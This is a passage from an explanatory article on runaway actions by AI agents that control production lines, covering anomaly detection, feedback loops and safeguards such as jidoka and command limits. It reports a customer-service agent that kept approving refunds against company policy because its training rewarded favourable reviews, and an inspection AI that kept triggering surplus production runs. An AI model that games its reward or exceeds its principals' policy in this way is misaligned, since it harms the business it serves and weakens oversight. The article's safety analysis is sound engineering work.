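# Runaway actions by AI agents that control production lines, and the safeguards that stop them

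## What a runaway action is and what an AI agent controls in a factory

A runaway action is a command that an automatic system repeats or keeps in force because the signal that should end it never arrives, or because the system misreads that signal. Conventional automation can cause runaway actions, as when a pump keeps filling a tank because the level gauge is stuck. An AI control agent is software built on a learned model that reads plant data and issues commands or production orders without a person making each decision. It can also cause a runaway action by mistaking a normal but unfamiliar product for a fault and giving the same wrong response each time the product appears.

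The closest thing to a public example from a factory involves a beverage maker that put holiday labels on its cans. The company's AI system did not recognise them and kept triggering production runs. By the time people noticed, the company had several hundred thousand excess cans.

The story comes from one CNBC article, which Barbara Booth wrote around 1 March 2026 and which names no company. The other versions are retellings. DigitalToday, a South Korean news outlet, gives the case a single sentence, as does Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which credits Booth. A blog post, Future Humanism's *Silent Failure at Scale* (2026), has a fuller version but gives no source for the added detail. It says that developers had trained the system to find packaging errors, and that after working for months it mistook the new labels for defective product and triggered extra runs to compensate. None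 of the three retellings identifies who told the story, when it happened, how long the extra runs went on or what they cost. The case is plausible and useful for thinking through a mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

The holiday can was an unfamiliar input, meaning that it was unlike the data engineers had used to train or calibrate the model, whether or not it had a defect. Many inspection systems use an anomaly detector, a model that scores how far an item departs from examples of normal product (whether the beverage maker had one is unknown). Engineers call it a false reject when an inspection system classifies a sound can as defective. A false reject alone wastes one can. That error can lead to several hundred thousand cans only if the inspection result is passed to something that can start production, which depends on where the agent is in the plant's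 controls.

### The levels of plant control

Engineers usually describe those controls as a stack of levels called the Purdue Model. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use the model to sort the places where AI can be used in a plant. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or move physical equipment.

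The sensors and actuators are at the bottom, level 0. On a canning line these would include the photocell that counts cans, the valve that fills them and the motor that drives the conveyor.

Level 1 contains the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and heaters by fixed logic. A conventional PLC program has no learned component, but CISA notes that some modern controllers also run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies locally or keeping equipment in a known safe state.

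Level 2 is supervisory control, the screens and servers operators use to watch and adjust a line. Much of the adjusting is changing setpoints. A setpoint is the target value, such as a temperature or a speed, that a controller is meant to hold. For example, if an operator enters 72 degrees, the controller opens and closes the steam valve to hold that temperature.

Level 3 includes the manufacturing execution system, the software that releases production orders to the line and records what the line made. The business networks on levels 4 and 5 handle matters like sales and purchasing.

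Commands generally have larger effects at higher levels of control. A PLC output moves one valve, but a released order can set a whole line running for hours, with every level below carrying it out correctly. If the story of the beverage case is right, the system acted at level 3 or had a path to it, and the fillers, conveyors and PLCs underneath would have shown no fault because they were making cans as ordered.

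In December 2025 CISA described a fairly clear division between predictive models, used on levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), used on the business levels and working with plant data only after it was exported, if at all. A year later, the division is less clear.

### What an agent can do at each level

An agent's authority matters more than the kind of model it uses. In shadow mode, an agent has no authority. It runs on live data, but its commands are recorded and not carried out. Four kinds of authority cover most other cases.

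| What the agent may do | Where its output goes | What a repeated mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | An operator's screen, at any level | The same bad suggestion, until the operator either follows it or stops reading |
| Change a setpoint | Supervisory control, which passes it to the controller | A temperature or speed that moves further and further from the right value, with the controller holding each new target accurately |
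| Release an order | The manufacturing execution system | Surplus product, and materials gone |
| Write to a PLC | The controller's memory or its program | A wrong action on every machine cycle, until someone restores the old values or program |

Craft Bank, a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, used AI in an advisory role. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes how a learning algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa worked out a fermentation temperature schedule in a simulation. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation time fell from 336 hours to 240. The brewmaster could have caught a bad schedule during the review or while checking the beer by taste and smell as it fermented.

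The same algorithm has far more authority at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025), several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, the step that strips carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulated plant, evaluated their reliability, and brought them in over three phases. It also connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. Control Global reports that the plant initially used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less power, and that operators intervened less often, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Less intervention is a benefit in ordinary running, but it also means that people look closely at what the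 agents are doing less often. Similarly, CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

Fadhili's agents learned by trial and reward in simulation and are not language models. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global that generative AI can add results and recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". In closed-loop control, the system measures the effect of its own action and corrects itself with no person in between.

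Language models are nonetheless used at the level of orders and planning. NVIDIA (2026) describes a blueprint for a "factory manager agent" that uses an LLM to interpret tasks and coordinate more specialised agents. At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, agents built on the blueprint handle rush orders by running simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner does not have to query each system in turn. The developers who install the blueprint define which decisions require operator review. These settings determine whether a simulated plan becomes a released order without anyone's approval, so someone assessing such an installation should ask to see them.

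NVIDIA also gives a reference example for a circuit-board line. An alert from optical inspection leads to a second inspection, a robot takes the board to rework, and an agent investigates the cause and writes a report. The inspection result sets machinery in motion, but the agent only recommends a correction. These descriptions come from a vendor writing about its own product. There are few public accounts of agents that release production orders without approval. The beverage case would be one, if it happened as told.

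Writing to a PLC is the deepest kind of access, because it can change the fixed logic that the other kinds rely on. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, present an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA that writes PLC programs. It has four levels of access: advice in text, code on request, compilation that the engineer triggers, and deployment to the controller, which the engineer must explicitly confirm. Their demonstration plant sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. The list of signals and labels did not give the model enough information, so the engineers also had to explain where the disc magazines were and which way the belt carried the discs. Kersting and Benndorf have shown the system only on this plant and have not yet evaluated it quantitatively. Successful compilation is a weak basis for confirming deployment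 because, as they point out, it does not establish that a program does the right thing, which takes a test on real hardware or an expert's review.

### Runaways, crashes, single errors and attacks

Most commands in a plant have a condition that ends them. A filling valve closes when the flow meter reaches the set volume, and an order for 10,000 cans finishes when the counter reads 10,000. In a runaway, the plant accepts the command and the equipment carries it out properly, but the condition that should end it never registers. The harm grows with time or with the number of repeats until something outside the loop stops the action, such as a person, a fixed limit or an empty store of blank cans.

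A crash is close to the opposite of a runaway action, because the software halts and an alarm or a dead screen usually makes that obvious. Plants are well practised at noticing crashes, which can give false comfort, because a check for crashes may catch none of the errors that matter here. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports 243 attempts by AI agents to build simulation models of factories. Apart from attempts that a limit cut short, every failure was a silent error, in which the model built and ran but gave a wrong answer. A gate that tested whether the model would build and run covered 216 of the attempts and blocked none. Fifteen of the 30 silent errors were the same mistake. The agent had stopped two workstations for the operator's break but had not stopped the operator, so the simulation counted the break as busy time and put utilisation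 at 0.94 instead of 0.88. Eight checks on how the model behaved flagged 16 of the 30. The experiments involved no real machines, so the figures do not transfer to live control, but they do show that running without errors can be very weak evidence that a model is right.

A failure can be silent in this sense even when the data show signs of it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 incidents in one LLM agent system in everyday use, and counts at least 28 occasions when some part of the system had registered an error but nobody was told in a form they could act on. New kinds of failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate even as defences were added. The study covers one software system, not a factory, but something similar could happen in a canning plant if the reject count rose in one database while warehouse stock rose in another, and nobody had the job of comparing them.

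Unlike a runaway, a single wrong command has a known size when the agent sends it. An agent that orders 10,000 unwanted cans once wastes 10,000 cans. If it repeats the order every time the reject count rises, the total waste cannot be known in advance. A single command can still do more damage than a runaway, for instance by opening the wrong valve on a hazardous process, so limiting repetition does not remove the need to limit each command.

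An intruder can start a runaway action deliberately. CISA lists manipulation of an AI system's data, models or software separately from model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because new data no longer resemble its training data. Some of the same safeguards will help against an attack. But unlike an accidental cause, such as a new label, an intruder will also look for the safeguards and try to disable them.

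One borderline case is a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy, which DigitalToday retells alongside the cans from an account by Suja Viswesan of IBM. In Future Humanism's version, the agent kept approving them because the first improper refund had brought a favourable review and its training rewarded favourable reviews. The approvals repeated much as the production runs did, but the fault lay in the target that the agent's developers had set, so better recognition of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped.

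### Safeguards, and the machine that stops itself

Safeguards against runaways come in three main kinds. A command limit is a fixed bound, enforced by something other than the agent, on the size, rate, number or total of the agent's commands. An interlock is a device or fixed rule that prevents or stops an action when a stated condition is not met. A human check requires a person to approve a command, or gives a person the information and the means to stop one.

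A command validator is rule-based software that checks each proposed command against the current state of the machine before the plant carries it out. Hazardous processes often also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state, in which it can do no harm. Some equipment may have to stay on in a safe state, such as the cooling pumps of a hot reactor. For any safeguard, engineers want to know the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed.

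Long before factories had computers, they had one useful safeguard, machines that stop themselves when something goes wrong. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda developed a power loom that stopped automatically when a weft thread broke. Toyota traces the principle it calls jidoka, or "automation with a human touch", to his looms. Under jidoka, a machine stops when it detects an abnormality, and a display board lights up to call someone over. Toyota UK's *Jidoka* distinguishes this mechanical form from human jidoka, in which operators can stop the production flow themselves when they notice anything suspicious.

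By the blog's account, the beverage maker's system instead responded to an apparent abnormality by making more cans. Under jidoka, the same misreading would have stopped the line at the first holiday cans, and whoever came to check would have found sound cans with new labels. The detector would still have been wrong, but the company would have lost only some minutes of production. Jidoka is also meant to make extra production to cover for defects unnecessary, because people find and remove the cause of the defect. Toyota's companion principle, just-in-time, would also have ruled out the extra cans, because it permits making only what customers need, in the amount they need, and no customer had asked for them.

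The loom's rule only partly applies to a learned model. A broken thread is a definite physical event, and in Toyota's description people first master a job by hand, learn what counts as abnormal in it, and only then build the detection into a machine. An anomaly detector instead measures how far something is from the examples it learned from, so any sufficiently new label could stop the line. The Erlangen factory makes more than a thousand products a year. A plant like that could not tolerate a halt at every changeover, and its operators would probably switch the detector off. In a continuous process such as gas treatment, an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous. Jidoka also depends on the machine detecting the abnormality. An agent that reads a stuck gauge as normal and keeps the pump running will never trigger its own stop, so the limit on how long the pump may run must be set where the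 agent cannot change it.

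## Why an unfamiliar product is read as a fault

Besides anomaly detectors, automated visual inspection often uses classifiers, which sort each image into one of a fixed list of classes. Either kind of model could reject a can with no defects because its label is new, but the errors have different causes and need different remedies.

### How a classifier arrives at a confident wrong label

A closed-set classifier has to choose a class from its list, whatever is in the picture. Suppose that a classifier on a canning line has the classes "sound", "dented" and "misprinted". It gives each image a score *s* for every class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

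pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The three probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing over for "none of these".

Each made-up score below is the similarity between an image of a fault-free can with a holiday label and a written description of one class.

| Class | Similarity | Similarity × 100 | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.21 | 21 | 1.7% |
| Dented | 0.22 | 22 | 4.7% |
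| Misprinted | 0.25 | 25 | 93.6% |

"Misprinted" leads by only 0.03, which is weak evidence. Softmax on the raw similarities would give each class a probability of about a third. Multiplying the similarities by 100 first turns the small lead into near certainty. *Beyond CLIP* (2026), a comparison of defect-detection models, uses this multiplier when it tests CLIP, a model that matches images to text, without giving it any example images. Classifiers trained on labelled images usually have no fixed multiplier, but training widens the gaps between their scores, which has much the same effect.

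Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 71, 72 and 75 give the same probabilities as 21, 22 and 25, so a can that matches every class badly may get the same probabilities as one that matches every class well.

Engineers can partly correct overconfidence. *Beyond CLIP* uses Platt scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right on a separate set of labelled images. If that set has no holiday cans, though, the correction isn't fitted to them.

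### How an anomaly detector scores difference

An anomaly detector avoids the forced choice by working only from normal examples, sometimes very few of them. Vision Systems Design's *Distillery Tests Vision System to Improve Manual Processes* describes an AI tool that helps employees apply labels by hand. The distillery taught it with one "golden reference" image of each product. A seasonal label would differ from all of those images until someone added an image of it.

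PatchCore, an anomaly detector, uses a neural network to convert small patches of each normal image into lists of numbers called features, which it stores. When a new can arrives, it measures how far each patch of the can's image is from the closest stored match. The largest distance becomes the anomaly score for the whole image. On a holiday can, a patch showing part of a snowflake has no close match, so the can scores high.

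Engineers then choose a threshold score, and the line rejects any can that scores above it. They rarely have many defective examples, so they generally set the threshold using sound ones. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, shows how to do this with a stated level of confidence. For a false reject rate of at most 10%, Deng sorts the scores of 150 sound images and uses the 142nd lowest as the threshold, which gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is within the target.

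Stricter targets need more images. For a target of 0.5%, even the highest score in the sample is a safe threshold only if at least one image of a sound product scored in the top 0.5% for such images. The chance that none of *m* images did is 0.995 to the power *m*, which falls below 5% at 598 images. A target of 1% needs 299 images.

Deng tested the method on images from *ISP-AD*, a screen-printing data set that includes real defects from the factory floor. With the 10% target, average false reject rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the calibration images, so Deng advises considering recalibration after changes to the camera, lighting, tooling, material or process. That list should also include a new label.

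This procedure uses no examples of defects. The threshold marks where sound, familiar product becomes rare, so anything beyond it may be broken or merely new. A heat map of the highest-scoring spots doesn't settle which it is. Deng compared each heat map with the outline of the defect in its own image and with outlines from other images. For one detector, the hot spots overlapped the right defect in 68.7% of cases and a defect from another image in 68.0%, so the overlap was almost no evidence that the detector had responded to the defect. On a second data set, of magnetic tiles, the hot spots did match the defects, at 26 to 30% for the right defect against 6 to 7% for one from another image.

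Whether a difference is a defect depends on the product's specification, which can change while the product looks the same. Saito, Kamiya and Hotta (2026), in *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity*, took defect types from a standard data set, declared them acceptable one at a time, and added half of the images of each to the training set as normal. They report that conventional detectors tend to keep giving such regions high anomaly scores, and so keep rejecting products that the new specification accepts. Their own method improved on the best existing one by only 0.59% on their measure of adaptation. Adding newly accepted products to the training set may therefore not be enough, and someone should check that the scores have fallen.

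### What the reject count means after a label change

A hypothetical line fills 100,000 cans in a shift, and its detector rejects 0.5% of sound cans and 90% of defective ones. The assumed defect rate is 0.6%, the share of anomalies that *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists for a Bosch production-line data set of nearly 1.2 million examples. In this example, every can then gets a new label, which pushes every score over the threshold.

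| | Known label | New label on every can |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cans rejected | 497 | 99,400 |
| Defective cans rejected | 540 | 600 |
| Share of rejects that are sound | 48% | 99.4% |

Even on an ordinary day, almost half of the rejects are sound because sound cans far outnumber defective ones, and a plant can tolerate this. After the label change, the reject count is just the number of cans with the new label and gives no information about defects. An agent that treats every reject as a defect would calculate that the line had made no usable cans all shift. Even if only a fifth of the new cans crossed the threshold, the line would reject about 20,000 sound ones, forty times the usual number.

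The 0.5% figure is misleading here because it describes unrelated mistakes. If mistakes on known cans were independent, the chance of falsely rejecting ten sound cans in a row would be about 1 in 10²³, so ten rejects in a row almost certainly have a common cause. The cause could be a misaligned labelling machine, which needs repair; a dead lamp, which needs a new bulb; or a new design, which needs no action. The number of rejects is the same in each case, so it can't identify the cause.

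### Experiments under changed conditions

Researchers have measured how much detectors' performance falls when conditions change, mostly by varying the lighting and camera. By 2025 the leading detectors scored within a point of each other on the usual benchmarks. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with eight inspection scenarios and more than 8,000 images. The training images are all free of defects, and MVTec, which publishes the data, notes that the test images include lighting that may not appear in training. The best methods averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well a detector marks out the defective area. According to *SuperAD* (2025), scores dropped below 30% in complex scenarios such as cans and rice, and one detector, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower on a strict version of the measure when the lighting varied.

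Comparisons between benchmarks can exaggerate the effect. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROC results for PatchCore of 99.1% on the original MVTec AD and 71.0% on a set of aero-engine blades photographed under changed conditions, but notes that the objects and defects also differ. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50%.

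*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the same MVTec AD 2 products under regular and altered lighting. One version of the detector lost 5.1 and 6.7 points of AUROC under two of the lighting changes and 0.2 under another. Underexposure reduced performance, but overexposure had little effect. A second version lost less AUROC, but under one lighting change it lost more than twice as much accuracy as the first in locating defects. The choice between them therefore depends on how the production line uses the output.

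*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) reports much larger losses. Efe and Temizel studied products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a juice bottle with the wrong fruit on it. Software randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it by 20, 40 or 60%, or shrank the scene by 5, 10 or 15%. None of these changes adds or removes a part.

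| Detector | AUROC, original images | AUROC, mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The two detectors that performed best on the original images, SALAD and CSAD, got worse by the largest margin when the images were altered. At the strongest settings, both gave most images of sound products a higher score than the median defect in an unaltered image. SALAD still ranked images fairly well within any one condition, but all its scores shifted when the condition changed, so a separate threshold for each condition would recover much of the loss. CSAD became worse at telling sound products from defective ones even among images taken in the same light, which no change of threshold can fix.

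Efe and Temizel's own model is a classifier trained on normal images and on copies to which an image generator has added rule violations, such as two pins in a compartment meant for one. The version in the table was trained without darkened or shrunken images and still lost only 0.7 points. But it again relies on a closed list, because it must classify a new label as either a known normal product or a listed violation. The image changes were also simulated, and real low light adds noise and uneven shadows.

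*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing only the backgrounds in MVTec AD lowered popular detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 points. On a real line, the change may be gradual. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes how the appearance of normal products drifts as tools wear, material batches change and the light varies with the season.

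The most useful result for anyone running a line is that a detector can recover most of its lost performance without retraining. Detectors may fail on real photographs taken under new conditions because their features no longer separate sound products from defective ones, which would require retraining, or because the features still work but the stored examples of normal are out of date. To find out which, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, rebuilt only the stored examples, using 16 sound images from the new conditions. Detectors using four different feature networks had lost 20 to 45 points of AUROC on average, and the median recovery was between 93 and 99% of the loss. Four images were enough to recover much of it. Han and colleagues likewise gained 13.8 points on average across seven detectors from no more than eight sound images. In both studies, the images had been verified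 as sound.

None of these experiments put a new printed design on a familiar product, as happened with the holiday cans. A new label changes the product itself and often alters more of the image than a dimmer lamp does, which suggests that detectors would probably do no better with it. The experiments also did not test whether a few images of defect-free products would restore accuracy as well as they do after a lighting change, and Saito and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt.

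### Vision-language models as inspectors

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It has probably trained on many pictures of seasonal packaging, so it could in principle recognise a holiday label, but general models have been weak inspectors. *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The models learn mostly from web images, which look little like industrial ones, and they process each image separately, so they miss subtle differences between two pictures. The paper's specialised model reached 82.3% on MMAD, a multiple-choice inspection test. But *InspectorGPT* (2026) notes that some models trained to reason about anomalies became worse than their base models at telling defective items from normal ones.

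*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li et al., 2026) tested models small enough to run on a factory's own devices, using 410 images and nearly 12,000 questions. On multiple-choice questions about defects in a single image, the six models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored between 55 and 77%. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model included for comparison, scored 86%. When the models were also shown a defect-free example, one small model's score rose by 8.3 points and another's fell by 11.5. Blur and dim light lowered the small models' scores by only 0.8 to 2.4 points overall.

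Some questions had no valid answer, for instance because they mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The small models handled between 50% and 86% of these correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash handled 97%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to report that it does not recognise something. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. Arunan and colleagues asked one model whether a cable had any defects, and it described exposed, frayed wires. When they asked it to confirm that there were no major defects, it found none. An agent may send the same question thousands of times a day, so a badly worded question can produce the same error each time.

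A prompt can also fail to distinguish new products from broken ones. *MMR-AD* (2026), a data set for this kind of model, includes a prompt that presents a normal sample and asks whether a second image has any "anomalies (defects)". If the sample were an ordinary can and the second image showed a holiday can, a model that answered yes would correctly report an anomaly but also wrongly report a defect.

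### Detecting the unfamiliar

Engineers have four main ways to detect that an input lies outside what a model has learned.

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a classifier with an extra label, "reject", which it assigns whenever its highest class probability is below a chosen value. Raising that value reduces errors but rejects more items. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) lists a variant that uses entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. Neither method helps when the model is confident and wrong. In the made-up example, the holiday can was classified as "misprinted" with 93.6% probability, so a 90% threshold would not reject that classification.

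The can's features are far from those of every known product, so distance in feature space would catch it. But an anomaly detector already uses this distance, so a large value cannot separate new items from defective ones. How the distances vary across the image can help. Cao and colleagues observe that a change of light shifts nearly every patch of an image, while a local defect shifts only the patches it covers. They estimate the image-wide shift from altered copies of the training images and reduce it. Without any images from the new conditions, their method reached an AUROC of 87.6% on aero-engine blades, against 79.5% for the best earlier method. On cans, though, this pattern can lead to both false alarms and missed faults. A small printed snowflake would look like a local defect, and a print run in the wrong colour would look like a change of light.

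Another approach is to run several models and treat disagreement as a warning. This works when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same images may make the same ones. CSAD and SALAD, for example, both scored darkened images of sound products above typical defects, so their agreement would have seemed to confirm faults that weren't there.

For each possible label, conformal prediction compares the new item with calibration items that have that label. It keeps the label unless the item is stranger than, say, 95% of them. If no label is kept, the resulting set is empty, which is a natural way to express "not recognised". The method guarantees a limit on how often the true label is missing from the set, but only if new items come from the same source as the calibration items. A new design breaks that condition. Its set may still be empty, but it may also contain only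 "misprinted". A new kind of defect can also produce an empty set.

All four can flag that something is unusual but can't reliably tell whether it is wrong. The information needed to tell is usually in a specification or a marketing plan, not in the image.

### A third answer, and what it costs

The most important design choice is therefore to give the inspection system a third possible result, "not recognised". The system should pass a can that is close to known sound product and report a defect only when the can matches one that engineers have specifically defined. Any other can should trigger a hold and a question to a person, never a repair action such as changing a setpoint or ordering replacements. On a canning line, a hold can mean setting the cans aside and pausing the agent's response. In a continuous process, it may mean keeping the present setpoints.

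The defect classes need narrow definitions for this to work. "Misprinted" is too broad, because it fits a new label design as well as a printing fault. "Smeared ink" or "label more than 2 mm off centre" would be much safer.

The person who answers can look at the cans and the production schedule. If the label is new and the cans are sound, images of those cans can also serve as the verified examples that Cao and colleagues found so effective. The person has to look before answering, because approving a defective can without checking would add it to the examples of normal cans.

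Asking a person takes time, and a badly chosen threshold can waste a lot of it. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier of surface defects that sends an image to human review when its confidence is below 0.90 or its top two classes are within 0.10 of each other. Of 270 test images, 237 (88%) went to review. The classifier had made only two errors and the review caught both, so the other 235 reviews were unnecessary. Both errors had a confidence below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. But that threshold is chosen in hindsight from two errors, and the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the result does not show how the system would handle a new product.

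The threshold can instead be based on costs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) traces this idea to Bartlett and Wegkamp, who assigned an explicit cost to each rejection. If a hold costs $200 and a wrong repair costs $2,000, the system should hold whenever the chance of being wrong is above 10%. This rule works only if the estimated chance of error is accurate. In the made-up holiday can example, the estimate is 6.4%, so the rule would let the repair go ahead. The system should therefore also hold when a product differs too much from known products, whatever the confidence.

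On the made-up canning line, one question for every false reject would mean about 500 questions in an eight-hour shift, or roughly one a minute, which is too many for anyone to answer properly. A better rule is to divert single cans without asking and hold only when, say, ten of any fifty are unrecognised. Scattered errors at a rate of 0.5% would practically never trigger a hold. The remaining needless holds would come from real but harmless changes, such as a new label, a replaced lamp or a different can supplier.

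If each of those took ten minutes to resolve, a line with 50 such changes a year would lose a little over eight hours, which is a small loss compared with several hundred thousand surplus cans. A plant like Siemens' in Erlangen, with more than a thousand products a year, could lose about 170 hours if every product caused one hold. It would need to add most new products to the examples of normal before their first run, when testing a new label takes no production time.

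## Why the agent keeps acting: tracing the feedback loop

False rejects can lead to several hundred thousand extra cans only if the agent responds to them by ordering more cans and the new cans don't change its readings. Engineers can check for both conditions on paper before connecting an agent to a line.

### How to trace a loop

To trace a feedback loop, an engineer takes one action at a time and records the reading that triggers it, the rule or model that turns the reading into a command, what the command physically changes, and how that change affects the reading. For example, when the gauge on a tank reads low, the controller starts a pump. Water enters the tank and lifts the gauge's float until the controller stops the pump.

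The engineer then asks whether the action can ever remove the signal that triggered it. If it can't, the agent will keep acting until something outside the loop stops it.

This question is worth asking twice. The first time, the engineer assumes that everything works, and the answer is almost always yes, because otherwise nobody would have built the loop. The second time, the engineer assumes that the reading is wrong in some particular way (stuck, zero, out of date, or taken from a product the model does not cover) and follows the same route again.

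| Signal | Action | Can the action remove the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reads low because the tank is low | Run the pump | Yes |
| Gauge reads low because its float is stuck | Run the pump | No |
| Detector rejects cans because the ink is smeared | Clean the print head | Yes |
| Detector rejects cans because the label is new | Make replacements with the same label | No |
| Detector rejects cans because the label is new | Print darker | No, and the label moves further from those the detector knows |

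The first two rows have the same reading and the same command, so an agent that sees only the gauge cannot tell them apart. In the last row, the action strengthens the signal, so an agent that responds to higher anomaly scores with larger corrections would change the print faster and faster.

The effect of an action often passes through several systems, such as a camera, a stock database and a planning program, before it changes the agent's reading. If the chain breaks at any point, the reading stops updating and the agent keeps acting, just as a tank keeps filling when its float is stuck. So the engineer needs to know where each number comes from, what updates it and how old it can be when the agent uses it.

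### Integral windup

Ordinary controllers with no AI in them can have the same fault. Many of them hold a setpoint with a rule of this form, where *e* is the setpoint minus the measured value:

output = Kₚ × e + Kᵢ × ∫ e dt

The first term responds to the present error. The second, the integral term, adds up the error for as long as it lasts, so even a small error eventually produces a response big enough to remove it. This works only if more output reduces the error.

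Suppose a heater should hold 72 degrees but is stuck at 70 because the steam pressure is low. The steam valve starts 80% open, and the integral term raises the demanded opening by one percentage point a minute for each degree of error. After ten minutes the demand reaches 100% and the valve is fully open. Because the error remains, the demand keeps rising, and after half an hour it is 140%. If the steam pressure then recovers and the temperature rises to 74, the demand falls by two points a minute. If we ignore the proportional term, the valve would stay fully open for another 20 minutes while the product was too hot.

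Control engineers call this integral windup. The usual fix is to stop adding to the sum while the valve is at its limit, which the controller can detect. This helps much less if the thermometer is stuck at 70. The sum stops growing, but the valve stays fully open and the product keeps getting hotter, because nothing the heater does can change the reading. Stopping the heating requires a separate measurement, such as a second thermometer that cuts off the steam.

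An agent that orders production to close a gap in its stock figures keeps ordering for as long as the gap lasts, just as a heater's controller keeps adding to its sum of past errors until the temperature is right. An engineer can reset that sum to zero but can't undo the production of surplus cans.

### Two loops on one canning line

An invented canning line fills 1,200 cans a minute. Its inspection system has just met a new label, which it mostly fails to recognise.

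In the first version, the agent has an order for 100,000 cans and runs the line until the inspection system has recognised 100,000. The line therefore has to make the size of the order divided by the share of cans recognised. If the system recognises 5% of them, that is 100,000 / 0.05 = 2,000,000 cans.

| Share of cans recognised | Cans made to fill the order | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 100,503 | 1.4 hours |
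| 80% | 125,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 50% | 200,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 5% | 2,000,000 | 27.8 hours |
| 0% | No end | No end |

After five hours at a 5% recognition rate, the line has made 360,000 cans and the system has counted 18,000. The loop will eventually end, because every recognised can brings the count closer to its target, but it will take about twenty times as long as it should. An operator's screen would show the order 18% complete and progressing steadily, and a check on whether the count was still rising would find nothing wrong. The photocell at the filler would reveal the fault within ten minutes, when it would have counted 12,000 cans against the inspection system's 600.

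In the second version, the agent keeps a stock of finished cans and decides at regular intervals how many to order:

order = target stock − recognised stock − stock on order

The target is 50,000 cans and the warehouse starts empty, so the first order is for 50,000. The run takes about 42 minutes. Until it finishes, stock on order is 50,000, so the formula correctly gives zero. When the run ends, the manufacturing execution system closes the order and stock on order drops back to zero. Recognised stock should then rise by 50,000, but the inspection system has recognised none of the cans, so recognised stock stays at zero. In the next planning cycle, the agent orders another 50,000. Eight cycles produce 400,000 cans, which takes one eight-hour shift if the agent plans every hour, or just over a week if it plans once a day.

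Each of these orders is a normal size and follows correctly from the figures. The formula also prevents ordering twice for the same shortage while a run is under way. The fault is in the handover, when cans are subtracted from one figure but never added to the other.

It hardly helps if the agent recognises only a few of the cans. If *T* is the target and *r* is the share it recognises, the total made after *n* cycles is (T / r) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ). With a target of 50,000 cans and 5% recognised, the total is about 337,000 after eight cycles and keeps climbing towards a million.

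These totals resemble the beverage maker's surplus because the example's numbers were chosen to produce a similar result. Public information doesn't show which of the two loops the company had, if it had either.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented runaway of this form happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, rather than in a factory, and it did not involve AI. The firm's trading software stopped keeping track of what it had already bought and sold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

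Knight's order router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split each into smaller child orders that it sent to the exchanges. A function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the share count to an earlier point in the router's program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was filled, which did no harm as long as nobody used it.

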